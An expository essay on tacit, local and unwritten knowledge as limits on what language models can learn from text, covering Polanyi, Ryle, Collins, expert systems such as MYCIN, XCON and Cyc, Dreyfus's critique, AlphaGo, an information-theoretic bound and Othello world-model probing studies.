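# Tacit, local and unwritten knowledge as limits on what AI gains from text

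## What does it mean for knowledge to be missing from text?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but have not stated, or cannot fully state. Its opposite is explicit knowledge, which someone has put into words, formulas, diagrams or code that others can use. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" in the 1950s, and sociologists, economists and management scholars have argued about the idea since. It matters for artificial intelligence because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn chiefly from written text. These models cover more subjects than any person can, and some people expect that breadth to make advanced AI very powerful. Others answer that much of the knowledge people act on was never written down.

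Recipes for pickled walnuts are a small example of knowledge missing from text. Havard (2019), in *'Preserve or perish'*, followed five from seventeenth-century English household books and kept getting stuck. One writer wanted "the best wine vinegar", and Havard could not tell whether that meant the most expensive, the sharpest or the kind made from a particular wine. Another told the cook to boil the nuts until "a little softish but not to be to soft". Havard took this to mean soft enough for a sharp knife to pass through, without knowing whether the writer meant that. A third told the cook to slit each walnut and push in half a clove, but did not say which way round. Havard tried it sideways, found that the nail-shaped clove would not go in, and turned it.

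The writer could have settled the question about the vinegar with one more sentence, and trying the recipe settled the one about the clove. How soft the walnuts should be is harder to settle in writing. A cook who had made the dish could tell by pressing a walnut when it was ready, but might not be able to describe that softness any better than the book does.

Management scholars tell a better-known story about engineers developing a home bread-making machine. Their prototype did not make tasty bread, and a master baker could not tell them what they were missing. One engineer apprenticed herself to him and noticed that he twisted the dough as well as stretching it. According to the story, the twist was what the machine had lacked. Gourlay doubts this in *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, because taste comes from the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking. The engineers may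 have credited the twist with an improvement that came from some other change. Gourlay also argues that they did not move the baker's skill into the machine, but redesigned the job until a machine could do it, much as people learned to fly without copying birds. The skill a person needs for a job may therefore not show what a machine can't do, since a machine may be able to make good bread without the baker's knowledge.

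### What a model takes from text

A language model begins as a very large set of numbers, called weights, with random values. Its developers assemble a training corpus of web pages, books, papers and computer code, and split the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point in the text, the model uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probability *p* to the token that did come next, its penalty is −log *p*, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. After each batch of text, an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights slightly in a direction that would have reduced the penalty.

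Learning facts lowers the penalty, even though this procedure doesn't explicitly involve them. A model whose weights somehow encode that Paris is the capital of France will predict the next word better in thousands of documents. Trott gives a less obvious example in *Language models and the ineffable*. To say what "it" refers to in "When the rock smashed into the vase, it broke", a reader seems to need some experience of rocks and vases. Trott expected this, and was surprised that some models trained only on text handle such sentences much as people do.

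The same penalty applies to a page on contract law and a page on beekeeping, so one model ends up with some command of both, which is what text-derived breadth means. Developers then train their models in other ways, such as reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to how well it does on the tasks it attempts. Many models also take in images and sound. But the breadth comes mostly from text, and the objection is about text.

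### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

The objection has a philosophical root in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a lecture Gilbert Ryle gave in London in November 1945. Ryle (1945) distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case, and argued against the idea that acting intelligently means consulting true propositions and then doing what they recommend. He imagined a clever chess player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent may learn them all by heart and still play badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position, or sees it and cannot apply it.

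More facts would not help him. If applying a maxim required knowing a further truth about how to apply it, then applying that truth would require another, without end. At some point a person has to be able to do the thing. Ryle made the same point about cooks. The recipes of Mrs Beeton, who wrote the standard Victorian household manual, describe how good chefs cook, but reciting them doesn't make anyone a chef. A person can also know a plain fact without being able to use it. Someone may be able to recite the distance from Oxford to Henley but be unable to use it to work out how far Oxford is from a village near Henley. Ryle called this the "museum-possession" of knowledge, as opposed to "workshop-possession".

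Philosophers still disagree about whether knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the majority since Ryle has held that know-how is to a considerable degree independent of knowing facts. Navarro's *Knowing how to* (2021) traces the current debate to a 2001 paper by Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson, who defended the view that Ryle had attacked.

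Ryle judges know-how by performance, so a language model that reliably played chess well would have a fair claim to it, however it learned. He also thought that teachers could instil mathematics, scientific method and literary style only through exercise and correction, and people practise all three largely on paper. The distinction between knowing how and knowing that is therefore different from the distinction between manual and written work. Ryle's argument does establish that a store of statements is not enough for know-how, and that practice with correction can supply what is lacking.

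Polanyi's thesis goes further. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). A stock example is that people recognise a friend's face in a crowd at once but cannot say which features they went by. Ryle's chess master runs out of things to tell without passing on his skill. Polanyi argues that people may be unable to see the grounds of their own judgements, in which case even an honest expert with unlimited time would leave things out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus built a related case against early AI. Some knowledge, though, is hard to put into words only in certain languages. Trott cites research in which English speakers agreed far better on words for what they saw than on words for what they smelled, while the Jahai, a hunter-gatherer people, named smells as consistently as sights.

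### Collins's three kinds

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, thinks the single word "tacit" covers three things that stay unsaid for different reasons.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unstated only because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the listener needs to hear. Havard's vinegar is one example, and so is much of what Collins found in the early 1970s among physicists who were building a new gas laser, the TEA laser. Those who worked from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, and then the laser did not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the top electrode. This kept one connecting lead short and its inductance low, which turned out to be what mattered. According to *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*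 (Collins and Thorne, 2026), the arrangement could spread by imitation and talk before the builders understood why it worked, and the explanation was published only later.

Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body and senses, such as balancing a bicycle or judging a cell culture by eye. Collins holds that people could, in principle, state this knowledge too. A physicist can write out the mechanics of a bicycle, but a child cannot learn to ride by reading them.

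Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and people gain it by taking part in the group's life. An everyday example is knowing what counts as rude. Collins allows that machines can do a great deal of a master baker's work, but not judge how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He also once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the standard design of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. They said they would not, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and the paper struck them as typical anti-relativity crankery. Collins and Thorne argue that experts learn to make such judgements mostly by talking, inside small closed groups to which language models have no access. Collins says that nobody can make collective tacit knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee",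 but he accepts that a scientific explanation of social life might turn up tomorrow.

*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is one large attempt to measure something like tacit knowledge. It draws on 317 million real judgements of 2.8 million texts, such as which papers a conference accepted, which code changes a project merged and which stories readers voted for. The study compared two ways of predicting these judgements. One used only criteria that a person could write down, scored by a program or a language model. The other also learned directly from the texts and judgements. The second did better in all seven fields, with some of the widest margins in peer review and creative writing, and the margin tended to grow with the number of people judging (a correlation of 0.46). One would expect that growth from Collins's account,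 although the paper does not call the margin tacit knowledge. The direct learner was itself a language model, so some of the taste that nobody managed to write down as criteria could still be learned from examples.

In practice the three kinds are mixed, and a baker uses all of them in a morning. This makes anecdotes about tacit knowledge hard to interpret. In another paper, Gourlay counted eight uses of the term, some of which cover things people know explicitly.

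### Four gaps, and what closes them

Besides the tacit knowledge involved in skill, a training corpus can lack local knowledge, withheld knowledge, and facts that nobody knows yet. Local knowledge, which the economist Friedrich Hayek made famous, consists of particular facts about a time and place, such as which machine on a factory floor is idle this afternoon. Anyone on the spot could state such a fact, but nobody writes it down, and it may be false by tomorrow. Withheld knowledge is written down but kept from the public by its owner, such as a company's process recipe, a classified report, or a patient's file. Facts that nobody knows yet include whether an untested compound damages the liver.

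Secrets fall into two of these gaps, because Collins classes them as relational tacit knowledge even though some are written down. A memo in a firm's safe gives whoever obtains it everything it contains, but anyone who wants a trick that the firm's engineers have never recorded has to get one of them to explain it.

*The Curious Language Model* (Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues, 2025) sorts knowledge by what a model must do to reach it. The first two kinds are in the model's weights, and the rest need an outside source.

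| Kind of knowledge | How the model reaches it | Example from Cooper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | It answers at once | The capital of France |
| Deliberative | It reasons step by step | How many video games someone has after selling some and buying several packs |
| Documentary | It looks up a document | How the latest official guidelines code acute bronchitis |
| Institutional | It asks a person | Who in an organisation can best help get a product idea approved |
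| Experimental | It runs a new experiment | Whether brain activity can be turned directly into video of a dream |

The boundaries differ between models. For example, knowledge of the symptoms of heart disease is documentary for a model trained on little medical text, and direct or deliberative for one trained on a lot.

Cooper and colleagues designed the scheme for a program that gathers information before it commits to an answer, and tried it out on simulated medical diagnosis. At each step the program considers several actions, such as asking the patient a question or ordering a test. For each it estimates the expected information gain, which is its present uncertainty about the diagnosis minus the uncertainty it expects to have left afterwards. It then picks the action with the highest value of

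expected information gain − λ × cost,

where λ sets how heavily cost weighs. Put this way, unwritten knowledge is something with a price, and the price is usually higher than that of a search.

Most of the gaps fit in the table. Withheld knowledge is documentary for anyone with access, so a model can read it once the owner shares the file. Local knowledge and relational tacit knowledge are institutional, because a person can supply them if the model finds the right person, thinks of the right question and gets a willing answer. Finding out what nobody knows takes an experiment. Somatic and collective tacit knowledge fit badly. Cooper and colleagues assume that questioning an expert will bring out whatever the expert knows, but the baker in the bread-machine story could not tell the engineers what they needed. His twist of the dough isn't experimental knowledge either, because they reserve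 that label for what no human expert knows. The table lacks a row for practice, in which a learner tries, gets corrected and tries again. Ryle recommended learning this way, and the engineer went to the bakery to do it.

### The objection as an argument

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. An AI system with expert knowledge of every subject covered in text seems able to gain such a lead, because it could combine virology, logistics and law without finding, hiring and coordinating experts in each. The objection to this view has three premises.

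1. Much decisive knowledge is unwritten or withheld.
2. A model trained on public text learns only what that text carries.
3. The other routes to the knowledge are slow or costly.

Therefore breadth confers less power than it seems to.

The conclusion is comparative, but all three premises could be true of a system that is weaker than its reading suggests and still stronger than any rival.

The word "decisive" matters in premise 1. Nobody disputes that people know things they have not written down, but the premise also requires that a plan would fail without some of that knowledge. Evidence on this comes from cases in which people tried to repeat a published experiment, or to rebuild a weapon or a production line, with the documents but without experienced colleagues. Studies of how organisations really work and estimates of how much writing is in private hands are also relevant.

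Premise 2 is ambiguous because a very large collection of texts may contain what a reader could work out from all of them together, as well as what each author stated. Collins and Thorne lean towards the narrower reading, which counts only what authors stated. They argue that when models suddenly get better at a particular kind of question, this can be because people have since written the answer down or because developers have adjusted the model by hand. Researchers can test this by setting models problems whose answers appear in no document. For work that is supposed to need experience, they can also measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than with other resources such as the internet alone.

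Premise 3 concerns prices and speeds, so it could become false while the other two stayed true. It depends on how long a model takes to build up a skill by practising on a computer, how much data a robot needs before it can do a manual job, what owners charge for private records, and how readily people answer when an AI system asks. These should be compared with the limits on human organisations, which also lack most of the world's unwritten knowledge and spend years on apprenticeships to acquire what they do have.

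## What happened when engineers tried to write expertise down for machines?

Long before language models, AI researchers tried to give computers expert knowledge by asking experts for it. They called the resulting programs expert systems. Each had a knowledge base of rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then this conclusion follows", and an inference engine, a general program that worked out which rules applied to a given case. "Knowledge engineers" interviewed an expert, wrote rules, tested them on real cases and went back to the expert with the mistakes.

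In 1965, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg and others began work at Stanford on DENDRAL, a program that worked out the structure of organic molecules. A mass spectrometer breaks molecules up and measures the masses of the fragments, from which a chemist infers how the atoms were joined. An amine with the formula C₂₀H₄₃N could have any of 14,715,813 structures, even ignoring differences in three-dimensional arrangement. Chemists' rules about how molecules break let DENDRAL discard whole groups of candidates at once, and for a few families of molecules it did about as well as expert chemists.

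### One rule from MYCIN

MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s, advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It had several hundred rules. Translated into English, one was roughly "If the organism stains gram-positive, is round and grows in chains, then there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus." The 0.7 is a certainty factor, which expresses how strongly the experts thought the conditions supported the conclusion, with 1 meaning certainty.

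The inference engine worked backwards from the question. To identify an organism, it found every rule that could name one and tried to establish the conditions, either through further rules or by asking the doctor. Suppose the doctor was certain about the stain (1.0) but less sure about the shape (0.8) and the chains (0.9). MYCIN took the lowest of these and multiplied it by the rule's own factor, which gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If another rule also supported streptococcus, with a strength of 0.4, that evidence closed four tenths of the remaining gap to certainty:

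0.56 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.56) = 0.736.

Someone still had to look through the microscope and recognize that the round cells formed chains. The rule took that observation as input, so its writers never had to describe the skill needed to make it.

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, tested the program on ten difficult meningitis cases. Five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and MYCIN each prescribed from the same written summaries. Eight outside specialists then rated these prescriptions and the treatment the patients had actually received, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. The raters found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists and 30% for a medical student. The best specialist got 62.5%, two ratings out of eighty behind MYCIN, so the trial is better evidence that MYCIN matched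 specialists than that it beat them. Yu and colleagues credited MYCIN's thoroughness, since it did not overlook rare diseases and gave weight to clues such as a week of headaches before admission, which pointed to tuberculous meningitis.

But whoever wrote the summaries had already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. MYCIN also never went into routine use, partly because a doctor might have to spend half an hour typing answers to its questions.

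### XCON and the cost of keeping rules true

XCON, originally called R1, went into routine use checking computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation. Digital let customers choose the parts of their computers, so nearly every order was unique and somebody had to work out whether the parts would fit and function together. Conventional programs had failed at this. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes learning the basics from one of Digital's engineers and two manuals, and building a prototype of about 250 rules in three person-months. A typical rule had eight conditions and only moved the program on to checking whether there was panel space for a certain module.

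The prototype could configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He then showed its output to experts, who pointed out errors. When experts discussed one error, they usually mentioned several other things they associated with it, and five months later the program had about 750 rules. The special cases had required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. In a formal test on 50 real orders, the program made 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them concerned details finer than those the human configurers worked out.

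By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But Soloway and colleagues (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that the system had 6,200 rules and that about half changed every year, or roughly a dozen each working day. When two rules applied at once, the program selected the more specific one, which made exceptions easy to add but meant that nobody could be sure what a rule would do without knowing the others. Digital eventually designed a new programming language to make the rules easier to maintain. Wright (1993) called this upkeep the system's most serious drawback.

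People could state all of this knowledge. Engineers could say which cable a new disk drive needed, for example, but they had to keep supplying such details because Digital kept changing its products.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

*The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) is the usual source for the idea that acquiring knowledge is the bottleneck in building expert systems. Programmers could write an inference engine once and reuse it, but each new subject meant more interviews. In 1986, Gaines and John Boose planned a workshop on knowledge acquisition for some 40 specialists and received about 120 papers.

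The bottleneck arose partly because interviews are slow and experts leave out what seems obvious to them. McDermott's method helped with these omissions, because experts who could not list everything from scratch could often say what was wrong with a particular configuration. Much of XCON's missing knowledge was therefore relational, in Collins's sense, and experts supplied it when they saw the program's mistakes. Other subjects had no expert to ask. Stefik and Conway (1982), in *Towards the Principled Engineering of Knowledge*, pointed out that the usual approach assumed the knowledge already existed and that some expert could articulate it. Neither assumption was safe in their own field, complex chip design, because people were still inventing the methods. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the inflated expectations of the time with actual projects and offered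 guidelines for choosing tasks that suited the technique.

Douglas Lenat thought the trouble lay in what the experts' rules took for granted. In 1984 he and Mary Shepherd began Cyc, an attempt to enter common sense into a computer by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what his team typed in, such as that you have to be awake to eat, or that half a lump of peanut butter is still peanut butter while half a table is not a table. Authors leave such things out because stating them would confuse or insult readers.

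Lenat chose to write common-sense knowledge into Cyc by hand because he thought a machine could not learn from reading without already having some. In "the police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" is replaced with "advocated", it means the demonstrators. Lenat held that word statistics could not settle such cases. He hoped that about a million hand-written statements would be enough for Cyc to begin learning by reading in the mid-1990s.

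The team reached the million after a person-century of work. Nearly every statement had exceptions (a surgeon does see hearts), so they made each one true only by default and only in certain contexts. The breakthrough in learning did not follow. In 2016 MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's company was selling it to businesses and still interviewing experts for each job. Cyc had flagged one possible case of insider dealing after inferring that two people must know each other, because an organisational chart showed that they had once sat next to each other.

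Gaines's crowded workshop was part of a boom, and Cyc continued for decades after that boom ended. Liu, in *Cyc*, estimates that the project took 2,000 person-years and $200 million in total to produce 30 million rules. Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence in the result, though the company's secrecy makes that hard to check. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but admitted that he had never managed to use it.

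It is less clear why Cyc fell short. Common sense might contain something that no list of statements can hold. But inference was also an obstacle. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, explain that it becomes far too slow in a logical language rich enough to express whatever people can say in English. They report that Cyc found ways around this, and propose combining its explicit reasoning with language models. Cyc's outcome alone cannot show whether the statements were inadequate, too few, or too hard to reason with.

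### Dreyfus's case against rules

Hubert Dreyfus had been predicting trouble since 1965, when he wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. He developed his argument in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) and, with his brother Stuart, in *Mind over Machine* (1986). The argument starts by applying Ryle's regress to recognising which situation a rule is meant for. Dreyfus concluded that at some point people respond to a situation without applying a rule.

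Dreyfus then asked how a machine could identify which facts matter. Someone betting on a horse race normally considers facts such as the horse's age and past results. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner, and either could decide the race. Almost any fact might become relevant. A program that checked them all would never finish, and a program with rules for choosing among them would need more rules for when to ignore those rules. Dreyfus thought people avoid this problem because they are already involved in the situation, with bodies, needs and an upbringing that make some things stand out. If he was right, adding facts to Cyc could make the problem worse, since the program would have to check each new fact for relevance.

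The Dreyfus brothers also described five stages in becoming an expert. A novice driver follows rules that need no judgement, such as changing gear at a given speed. An advanced beginner starts to use cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver picks a goal and decides what to pay attention to. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, but still has to decide whether to brake. An expert slows down without having to decide. The brothers argued that when a knowledge engineer asks an expert for rules, the expert recalls the ones that beginners learn, so a program built from them should get no further than competence.

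To support their claim that experts do not reason their way to each move, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had the chess master Julio Kaplan play at five seconds a move while adding numbers read to him about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that strong players do not need conscious calculation for every good move. It doesn't show what their brains do instead, and a program might still be able to imitate that.

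### Suchman on plans and Collins on socialisation

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman challenged another assumption, that people act by carrying out plans. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a built-in expert help system. The designers had given the system a plan for each job, and it used the copier's buttons and sensors to work out which step the users had reached. It could not see or hear them. If they misunderstood an instruction but did something the sensors registered as correct, the system went on to the next step and left them more confused. Suchman compared a plan to the route a canoeist picks out above a set of rapids. The route helps the canoeist start in a good position, but it does not determine how they handle the boat in the rapids.

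Collins argued in *Artificial Experts* (1990) that machines lacking social knowledge often seem to work well because their users fill in what is missing. A calculator converts a height of 69 inches into 175.26 centimetres. Nobody gives their height to a tenth of a millimetre, so the user drops the decimals without thinking about it. Users of expert systems do the same when they phrase a question sensibly or ignore a silly answer. This ability is part of what he later called collective tacit knowledge. Collins held that people acquire it through socialisation, and that a machine outside the group cannot.

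### What AI researchers replied

Dreyfus had emphasized how badly computers played chess, and in 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat him at the game. Seymour Papert of MIT replied bluntly to Dreyfus's RAND report in a memo subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies".

Others responded to the argument itself. The regress of rules does not stop a computer from running, because its circuits carry out an instruction without needing another instruction for how to do so. Dreyfus could accept this and still ask how the machine gets from raw input to the neat conditions in its rules. To handle relevance, John McCarthy and other logicians developed default reasoning, in which a program assumes that things are normal until something indicates otherwise. Cyc used a version of this. Default reasoning can handle exceptions that someone has thought of, but the allergic horse is a problem because nobody thought of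 it in advance.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, disputed this account of expertise. He thought intuition was recognition. A chess master has stored tens of thousands of familiar patterns, each linked to a promising move. XCON fits this description well. McDermott had expected it to try out arrangements and reject the bad ones, but he found that with enough rules it hardly needed to search. At each step it "simply recognizes what to do". So a program made of rules could act without deliberating. In 1993 Alonso Vera and Simon replied similarly to Suchman, arguing that such programs can also respond to changing surroundings.

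MYCIN's results count against the Dreyfus brothers' claim that expert systems can't rise above competence, at least for cases that someone has already written up. The photocopier was a better test of what happens when nobody has prepared the situation for the machine, and its results supported the critics.

### Learning without stating the rule

All these arguments concerned programs whose builders wrote the knowledge in as rules. In machine learning, builders instead supply examples of a task with the right answers, or a way of scoring attempts, and a procedure adjusts the program until it does well. DENDRAL's team had tried this, and by 1976 their program Meta-DENDRAL was deriving rules of fragmentation from measured spectra. Some of the rules were new enough to publish in a chemistry journal.

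Dreyfus saw that neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of many connections, changed his argument. In 1988 he and his brother wrote that such networks might succeed where rules had failed, but they doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it shared human needs and something like a human body. This claim is separate from his argument about rules, and much stronger.

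In a 2014 paper, the economist David Autor gave the name "Polanyi's paradox" to the difficulty of automating tasks that people understand only tacitly. This difficulty helped explain why computers had replaced many clerks and machine operators, whose work follows set procedures, while employment grew both in the professions and in jobs like cleaning and personal care. Autor saw two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a limited machine can do the task, much as the makers of the bread machine redesigned the baker's job, or they can let a machine infer from examples what people cannot explain. At the time, he judged the results of the second approach uneven.

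Two years later AlphaGo, a program from DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Go had long been a standard example of intuitive skill, because strong players often say only that a move felt right. DeepMind first trained a neural network on some 30 million positions from games between good human players to predict the next move, which it did correctly 57% of the time. The program then played against versions of itself, and DeepMind adjusted it to favor the choices that led to wins. In 2017 a successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of the game and no human examples, and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to nil.

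That showed that a machine can acquire a skill without experts first explaining it. But Go is an unusually easy setting. The board shows everything that matters and each game ends with a clear result, so Dreyfus's question about relevance barely comes up. It comes up constantly in conversation, because any fact may bear on what someone has just asked.

Cheng (2026) goes further in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, arguing that no set of readable rules could fully describe a language model. Cheng's reasoning is that such rules would amount to an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. He illustrates the point with Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*. Each of Ding's cuts depends on the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones, the wear on the blade and several other factors, and the best value of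 each depends on the rest. With seven such factors and ten levels of each, a complete rule book would need ten million entries.

That is a good explanation of why people could not write the rules, but the proof doesn't work. The expert systems that proved weaker were the ones people built, with a few thousand rules or, in Cyc's case, some millions. Their weakness is little evidence about a set of rules a thousand times larger. A language model is a finite list of numbers and instructions, so it is completely explicit, though no human expert could have dictated it.

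### Denning's restatement, and what survives

The computer scientist Peter Denning (2026) restates this objection in *Turing's Mistake*, arguing that AI has ignored tacit knowledge and that machines can never have it. His publisher's summary, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*, lists five areas that he says "elude machine learning": common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and culture. He sees a "representation problem" behind all five, because computers can only process what has a physical encoding, and tacit knowledge is hard to encode when nobody can say what it is.

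The last step is the weak one. People can encode a skill without describing it, for example by recording a violinist. A program trained on many such recordings can pick up regularities that no violinist could name, and AlphaGo did this with Go. Denning himself says that neural networks will develop their own tacit knowledge, which humans will be unable to read. He therefore concedes that a machine can hold knowledge nobody has stated, and is left to argue that machines cannot acquire the human kind.

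Current systems provide the clearest evidence against Denning on common sense. He takes Cyc to have shown that experts rely on much that "cannot be articulated as propositions". Even if he is right, Cyc tested only propositions. In 2023 ChatGPT could still go wrong when Lenat and Marcus asked whether Romeo dies in the play, or whether skateboard wheels would work as well if they weren't round. Leading models now answer such questions easily, including the one about the police and the demonstrators, though nobody typed in the facts for them. Denning also says that language models will not reach the goal of the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges who talked to both for five minutes picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when the researchers had told it to play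 a particular character. This is the kind of test that Turing proposed, though five minutes of chat does not prove that a machine thinks as people do.

His other examples are of different kinds. The difficulty of describing bowing in words does not show whether a robot could play the violin beautifully, which is a question for engineers. Whether the robot would feel anything as it played has little to do with how capable it is.

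The critics were largely right about hand-written rules. People could not write enough of them to cover open-ended situations, and the rules they did write went out of date. But rules matched specialists on well-prepared medical cases and saved Digital a good deal of money, so it was wrong to say they could never rise above competence. The claim that a machine needs a human body and upbringing to behave sensibly now looks much weaker. Language models have neither, yet they cope with a range of subjects and situations that Dreyfus's argument implied they could not handle. But they learn from text written by people who have both, so this does not show that bodies and upbringing contribute nothing. Collins's version of the argument is stronger, because a group's standards keep changing and a machine trained on last year's examples still depends on the group's members for new ones.

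## Can a model learn from text what no author put into words?

English speakers say "a big old French clock" and hardly ever "a French old big clock". Few of them could state the rule, which puts size before age and age before origin, and few books mention it, though nearly all follow it. A model that gave both orders the same probability would predict many sentences less accurately, so training adjusts its weights towards something that works like the rule. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky described grammar as tacit knowledge, because it guides what people say even when they can't explain it. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) says the evidence that language models learn grammatical rules is fairly robust.

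Grammar is an easy case because people use the skill whenever they write. Sentences are its finished products, just as proofs, computer programs and short stories are the finished products of other skills. A training corpus contains enormous numbers of all of these.

The corpus contains only reports of baking, but people on baking forums write that their dough tore, how long they had kneaded it, which flour they used and what happened when they tried again. A model will predict such posts better if its weights capture how these things are related, even if none of the posters has worked that out. It can't learn how hard a baker presses the dough unless that pressure affects something in the text.

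### The information limit

Information theory makes this last point exact. Let K be the knowledge in question, T the text and M the trained model. The entropy H(K) measures how uncertain someone is about K before reading anything, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The information that K and T share is

I(K;T) = H(K) − H(K|T),

where H(K|T) is the uncertainty that an ideal reader would still have after studying all of T. If K shapes T, and developers train M only on T, then

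I(K;M) ≤ I(K;T).

This is the data processing inequality, and the proof is short. One can split the information that text and model together carry about K in two ways:

I(K;T) + I(K;M|T) = I(K;M) + I(K;T|M).

Once the text is fixed, the model can vary only through chance, such as its random starting weights, and that chance is unrelated to K. So I(K;M|T) is zero. Since I(K;T|M) can't be negative, I(K;M) is at most I(K;T).

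A model can learn at most what all its text reveals jointly, which can be much more than any author states. Suppose a factory uses either palladium or nickel as a catalyst, with equal odds, and its managers toss a coin to decide which metal to call "X" and which "Y". One memo states that the factory uses X. Another, from a different office, states that X is palladium. Each memo alone carries zero bits about which metal the factory uses, but together they carry the one bit needed to show that it uses palladium, which neither memo states. The objection's second premise, that a model learns only what its text carries, is therefore true if "carries" covers everything that follows from the documents together, but false if it covers only what they state.

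The inequality doesn't guarantee that a model will reach the cap, since training may miss patterns that an ideal reader would find. It also ignores how much computation reasoning takes. A theorem follows from its axioms, so an ideal reader of the axioms has no uncertainty left about it, and the inequality doesn't stop a model from proving something that nobody has proved. It does limit what a model can learn about facts that could have been otherwise and left no trace in writing, such as the recipe a firm happened to choose. This limit holds only while text is the model's sole source, since photographs, experiments or interviews with the firm's staff can add information.

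### Boards, cities and chess ratings

Researchers have tested whether models infer such things by training them on examples that depend on a structure the data never describes, then looking for that structure in the models. The best-known case uses the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the player then turns the trapped discs over. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs across the board, which depend on all the earlier moves.

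Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists used an arbitrary symbol for each of the 60 squares on which players can move. The model had no board, no rules and no information about which squares were neighbours. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time in games it had not seen, compared with 93.29% before training. A model trained on a much smaller set of championship games had an error rate of 5.17%. To rule out memorisation, the researchers picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another model without any game that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That model's error rate was still 0.02%.

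They then trained a second network, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with at least 25% for the same kind of probe on a model with random weights. When they altered the internal activity until the probe classified a disc as the other colour, the model's predicted moves changed too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the model's internal representation of the board helps cause its predictions.

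Simpler probes, which could only add up weighted signals, had failed on more than 20% of squares. Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The model recorded each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player about to move, and a simple probe could recover the board once the researchers looked for that. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, on the game and recovered the board from them with up to 99% accuracy.

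Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the board exactly and the random games contained no mistakes. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Johannes Treutlein, Dami Choi and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary knowledge. They further trained an existing chatbot model on the distances between named cities and a city identified only by a code number. Each distance places the unknown city on a circle around a named one, and a few such circles cross at only one point. Afterwards, the model could identify the city as Paris without working through the distances in its answer, and use this to answer other questions about the city. Models trained on the results of individual coin tosses could identify whether the coin was biased. The method was unreliable, though, especially with smaller models and more complicated structures.

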